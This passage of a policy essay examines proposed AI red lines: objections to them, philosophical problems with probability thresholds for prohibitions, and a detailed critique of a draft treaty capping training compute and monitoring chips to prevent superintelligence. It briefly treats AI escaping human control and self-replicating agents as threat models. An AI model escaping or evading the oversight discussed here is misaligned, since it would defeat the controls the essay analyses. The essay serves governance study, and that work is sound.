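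The incident channel could still help a later prohibition. The Future Society argues that records of accidents and near misses show where limits are needed and lead governments to take those limits seriously. But adding red lines to the channel might reduce what each side tells the other, because a government may hesitate to report an incident if the report would mean admitting a violation.

Some companies have also set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The Call quotes OpenAI's framework as saying that, above a critical level of cyber capability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This limit is conditional, because the requirement to halt ends once OpenAI decides that its own safeguards are adequate.

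None of these commitments, as reported, prohibits catastrophic-risk AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and Schwab and colleagues found that it mentions neither loss of control nor help with CBRN weapons.

### Objections to AI red lines

Critics say that the proposed lines are too vague to enforce. This criticism is fair for the Beijing statement and even more so for the Call, which does not propose specific wording. Supporters can reply that treaties often begin with a principle and acquire definitions in negotiation, and that a somewhat arbitrary line, like a speed limit, can still be useful. This reply works only if governments do negotiate. By Schelling's reasoning, rivals are also more likely to keep to a simple line than a complicated one, which favours "no AI may launch a nuclear weapon" over a list of cyber abilities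 that needs revising every few months. However, the simplest lines tend to restrict how AI is used, and may do little about the risks that worry the scientists most.

Another objection is that prohibitions would sacrifice benefits. The London participants acknowledged that strict limits could deprive children of useful tutoring, and that governments may fear falling behind economically if they are slow to adopt AI in power grids and water systems. According to Communications of the ACM, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that people wrongly imagine AI as a train on one track, with speed as the only choice, when there are many possible paths. He is right that a ban on self-replicating agents need not delay a cancer-screening program. But his reply does not address the vaccine model, where the same ability produces both the benefit and the danger. Supporters of banning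 that model have to accept the loss and explain why the risk justifies it.

Poorer countries have a similar worry that if only a few licensed companies can prove their models are safe, a capability-based limit could strengthen the monopolies that 79 states voted against in November. Supporters of the limit could respond by combining it with guaranteed access to permitted systems, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear energy to states that give up the bomb. That promise has caused decades of argument about whether the nuclear powers are keeping it.

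Governments also fear that rivals will cheat. The London participants expected some governments to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, arguing that everyone would benefit if their side won the AI race. The Call answers that even hostile states share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War. That example is awkward because the Soviet Union violated the convention with a secret weapons programme.

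States have a stronger selfish reason to obey a ban on AI that could escape human control than a ban on anthrax. A state that secretly stockpiles anthrax may hope to use it only against enemies, but an AI system that escapes its makers would threaten them too. This gives a rival reason to comply only if it believes the danger is real. If it thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand and the military advantage is large, it may still build the system. Offensive cyber tools are more like anthrax, since each government can expect to use them against others.

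Finally, many governments distrust global bodies. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported in November 2026 that an American representative told the Security Council in September that his country opposed global governance of AI development and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations. China's representative called for limits and close cooperation. Some of the London participants were wary of the UN because they feared that undemocratic states would weaken whatever it produced.

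Most of the London group preferred to start without a global treaty. Governments could write red lines into their purchasing rules, adopt model laws, and license independent inspectors to test AI systems. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Brazil, for example, could require companies to report serious accidents without waiting for the United States.

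These steps are easier to take, but a country that hosts no leading developer cannot stop a company abroad from building a model. It can only keep the product out of its own market, and the London participants warned that companies might skip strict countries and sell elsewhere. The Beijing scientists' proposal on market access would make strict countries harder to avoid, because developers would lose customers abroad if their home country's rules fell short. It would work only if enough large markets joined and many governments trusted the international audit it depends on.

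## Drawing the line when the harm is only probable

A soldier who tortures a prisoner has broken the ban on torture, whatever happens afterwards. A company that trains a large AI model has not harmed anyone yet and may never do so. The reason to stop it is that the model might escape human control or help someone start an epidemic. Anyone who wants an absolute ban on such acts must decide how likely the catastrophe has to be before the ban applies, and every simple answer has problems.

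### Two acts at four per cent

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) illustrates the problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Someone who believes that one must never intentionally kill an innocent person may shoot if the skier wants the ten dead, but not if he has failed to notice them, and nobody at the scene knows which is true.

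Banning every act with any chance of killing an innocent person would rule out driving to work, but a ban limited to acts certain to kill one would permit almost anything. Lee-Stronach (2018) explains in *Morality Under Risk* that Jackson and Smith therefore considered a threshold rule, which makes an act wrong if the chance is high enough, and found that this fails too.

Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people. For each skier, independently, the evidence leaves a 4 per cent chance that he is innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.84 per cent, so shooting both is not. The rule approves each shot and condemns the pair. With seventeen such skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person passes 50 per cent, though every single shot still satisfies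 the rule. (Unlike the threshold deontologists' threshold, this one measures how certain it is that the rule applies, not how much good is at stake.)

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues that a threshold works if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4 per cent chance of wrongful death, which is below the threshold. No skier faces the combined 7.84 per cent chance, so nobody can object to the pair of shots.

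Lee-Stronach points out that several risks can fall on the same person. If a patient needs three drugs, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of harming her, she cannot object to any one of them, yet the full course carries an 11.5 per cent risk. Catastrophic AI is more like her case than the skiers'. If two companies each train a model with a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone, every person alive bears both risks and can object to the combined risk of 7.84 per cent.

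Patrick Hawley, another philosopher, suggested discarding every option whose risk is above the threshold and then picking the best of what remains. The person with the rifle would therefore discard "shoot both" and shoot one skier. Lee-Stronach objects that this can discard the best option available. A doctor might have thirty urgent patients and two drugs. Drug A has a 90 per cent chance of curing each patient and a 10 per cent chance of harming them, while drug B has the reverse odds. Giving everyone drug A has about a 96 per cent chance of harming at least one patient, so even a 95 per cent threshold forbids it, although it is the better drug for every patient.

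Hawley's procedure also needs a single decision-maker who compares whole plans. Two rival AI companies each decide only for themselves, and each can truthfully say that its own model is under the limit even when their combined risk is over it. Only an authority over both companies could limit that combined risk.

Lee-Stronach proposes that a prohibition take the alternatives into account. An act would then be wrong if, for example, another available act had a lower chance of causing the forbidden harm. The doctor could give everyone drug A, because any other prescription is more likely to hurt someone. This approach is less suited to an arms race. A government that expects a reckless rival to build a dangerous system could argue that building one carefully itself is safer, and the rival could argue the same.

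### A number in place of a probability

Treaty drafters usually avoid the problem by banning something they can measure. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 160-kiloton test would have broken the treaty even if it endangered nobody, and no one would have had to estimate the probability of harm to prove the violation.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to do the same for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their fifteen-article draft treaty is an illustration, not a government proposal, and they describe its numbers as guesses that need further study.

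Article I forbids states from developing, deploying or seeking artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means", or permitting activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines ASI as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system had crossed this capability-based limit. Article II therefore adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation is trying to create ASI. An inspector then has to establish only how much computing power someone used.

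The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations, and hardware in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Article | Forbidden | Legal under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| IV, training | New models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ | Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits, using techniques on an approved list |
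| V, chips | Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site | Larger clusters at declared sites |
| VI, production | Making AI chips in plants without adequate monitoring | Monitored production, and tracked sales between members |
| VII, use | Running chips when inspectors cannot verify what they are doing | Running existing models and other permitted work |
| VIII, research | Work that the treaty's technical body classes as prohibited | Work that it classes as controlled, which states must monitor |

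Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Above that level, the developer must show its code and data to the technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts. The technical body can exempt projects it considers safe, such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose systems, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, advances in chip manufacture, and more powerful or efficient chip designs.

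Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models below that level to be dangerous with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves a margin for better methods. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty could not withdraw them, but it would ban modifying them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

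The threshold for supervision, 10²², is about what sixteen H100s can do in a week. Reaching 10²⁴ on the same machines would take two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to need permission, and a small unmonitored cluster is too slow to be much use for a forbidden project.

Any numerical limit on training runs will stop some harmless projects and permit some risky ones. A hundred legal runs may also together pose more risk than anyone would accept. The draft partly addresses this by requiring states to report all the larger runs to one body, which can study the resulting models and propose tighter limits for everyone.

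### Why a fixed threshold loosens

A fixed limit on FLOP becomes weaker every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years, and 243 times as much after five. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would achieve what a run of 10²⁴ achieved at the start.

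Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The threefold figure comes from a period when researchers were free to work on efficiency, so it may not hold under a treaty that forbids much of that work. Slowing efficiency gains is a main purpose of Article VIII. Without that article, states would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a simpler treaty that limits only computing, but accepts that AI would keep improving under it.

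The United States and China would initially control the thresholds, as the only founding members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other members can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to act on them.

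Each of the two governments therefore has a veto, as every party does in the CCW. Scher and colleagues value the veto because it would protect the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But here, rising efficiency means that a fixed threshold permits more and more without a vote, so a government that wants a looser limit can object to tighter ones and wait. Drafters could correct this by making the limit fall by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments agreed to hold it.

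### What inspectors could check

The rules on chips are the easiest to verify because so few companies make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the advanced processors that AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory they need. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still consider it feasible to monitor production. The largest data centres, with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand. Small clusters are much harder to find, so the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would be difficult to enforce.

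Finding a chip does not show what its owner is doing with it. Training a new model and running an old one make different demands on the hardware, so inspectors can generally tell them apart if they have access to the site. They could, for example, compare the owner's declarations with measurements of power use, or rerun some of the declared work. If they still could not verify how someone was using a cluster, the owner would have to switch it off.

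This would be intrusive, because foreign inspectors would have continuous access to private data centres and officials would see commercial secrets and personal data in the training material, although the draft requires safeguards against leaks. Armies and intelligence agencies also own large clusters. The draft lets sensitive sites replace some physical access with automated checks, which other members may regard as special treatment. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips would reduce the need for visits, but developing them would take two to five years, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

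It is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing model for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Later models have probably weakened that assumption. Scher and colleagues also warn that once AI can do a large part of AI research, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

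Checking the research ban would depend mostly on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview such people, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. These checks would probably expose a large secret project, but they might miss a few people with ordinary computers. The draft therefore also encourages whistleblowers by offering them asylum and cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. Even scientists who have done nothing wrong would have to answer a foreign government's questions about their work.

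Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and up to twenty inspections a year in any one country. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft also relies on the American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other. That may reassure the two governments, but smaller members would depend on whatever those services choose to tell them.

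### When the limit should end

A ban based on the risk of catastrophe should presumably end, or at least loosen, if that risk becomes small enough, unlike a ban on torture, which has no reason to expire.

Scher and colleagues propose that their treaty have unlimited duration. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems, that is, problems in getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. They would also want expert agreement that the methods work for artificial superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be long enough.

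The draft treaty lets a state withdraw on the same grounds as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but requires twelve months' notice. Before leaving, the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the remaining members may still act against it if it later pursues ASI. Leaving would therefore give a state very little freedom to do what the treaty forbids, unlike leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, after which states could lawfully lay mines.

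Finke looked for better ways to end such an agreement. Earlier arms-control and environmental treaties were little help, because none of those in the survey set conditions for ending once the treaty had done its job. They mainly deal with members who want to leave early. Finke then graded several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on computing, and none scored highly on both tracking the real danger and letting governments tell when it had been met. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research would be a better guide to the danger, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough.

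Finke recommends a five-year treaty. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Each could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose that period because a signatory might need to respond before an outsider finished a competing data centre, which has taken the fastest builders about four months. If no outsider could compete, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

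The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. The limit continues under the draft by Scher and colleagues but eventually lapses under Finke's. A signatory that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for Finke's treaty to expire. It could also demand something for agreeing to an extension, such as lower tariffs, so supporters would have to negotiate over the limit every few years. Finke suggests that the agreement of only some signatories could be enough, which would help if the reluctant state's agreement was not required.

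Governments can revise a limit without trading it away. Finke treats a cap on computing as a proxy for the danger, and thinks that a limit that captured the danger directly might never need relaxing. Such a limit might cover systems that can copy themselves unaided or do a large part of today's intellectual work, although nobody has yet defined these abilities precisely enough. Governments could therefore refuse to bargain over the creation of uncontrollable AI and still adjust the cap on FLOP. They would be trading away part of the limit if they raised the cap in return for a rival's offer of cheaper chips, but not if they raised it because researchers had shown that larger models are safe.

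### The case against the draft

Article XII allows members to use force if they have credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, is trying to build ASI. They may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. Force is meant to be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

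A government considering an air strike is in much the same position as the person with the rifle on the mountain. Under the training limits, inspectors do not have to estimate probabilities, but a government must still judge whether a half-finished building abroad is a data centre for ASI. A mistake could start a war between nuclear-armed states. The review offers little protection, because the council decides by consensus and could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the government that ordered it agreed.

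The legal basis for such strikes is also weak. A treaty cannot take rights away from states that have not joined it. The UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments deny that this covers a danger that has not yet taken shape. The prohibition of aggression is on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, so if Article XII authorised aggression, the treaty would be void.

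Scher and colleagues answer that governments already act this way, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. The strikes do show that governments are willing to bomb a technology they fear, but not that doing so is lawful or stops the technology for long.

The research ban would affect many people who don't want to build ASI. Under Article VIII, states may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. A lecturer who finds a cheaper way to train software on medical scans may not know whether it would also improve general-purpose models. American law has a similar problem with nuclear weapons data. The government treats this data as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech.

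Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect little damage outside AI, though the ban might have to be fairly broad within it. Their draft protects applied work such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and sets up an office to tell researchers which work is restricted. They also cite the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and accepted voluntary limits on genetic experiments. But those biologists helped write their own rules, while the rules on AI research would ultimately depend on two governments. Some safety research also needs capable models to study, so the halt could delay the work that is supposed to allow it to end. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, which would help if the council granted them freely.

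An authoritarian government would find a register of chips and researchers very useful. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, people would be giving up some privacy to prevent something that was not going to happen.

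The case for the draft depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks in nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, whereas engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves have failed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will think that the draft gives up decades of medical progress for almost no benefit.

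Scher and colleagues argue that uncertainty favours caution, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will be the dangerous one and nobody could undo the result. This should persuade people who think the danger is substantial but disagree about when it will arrive. It does not settle how small a chance would be acceptable, and without a threshold the same reasoning could justify forbidding almost any new technology. They add that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse. Those are reasons to slow down, but they give less support to an absolute ban, because Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive these harms.

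Other critics might find the draft too lenient. It leaves existing chips in use, so a state that broke the treaty could move quickly. If the chip industry were dismantled instead, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on inspections to give enough warning. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign, so they sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 are steps of a similar size.
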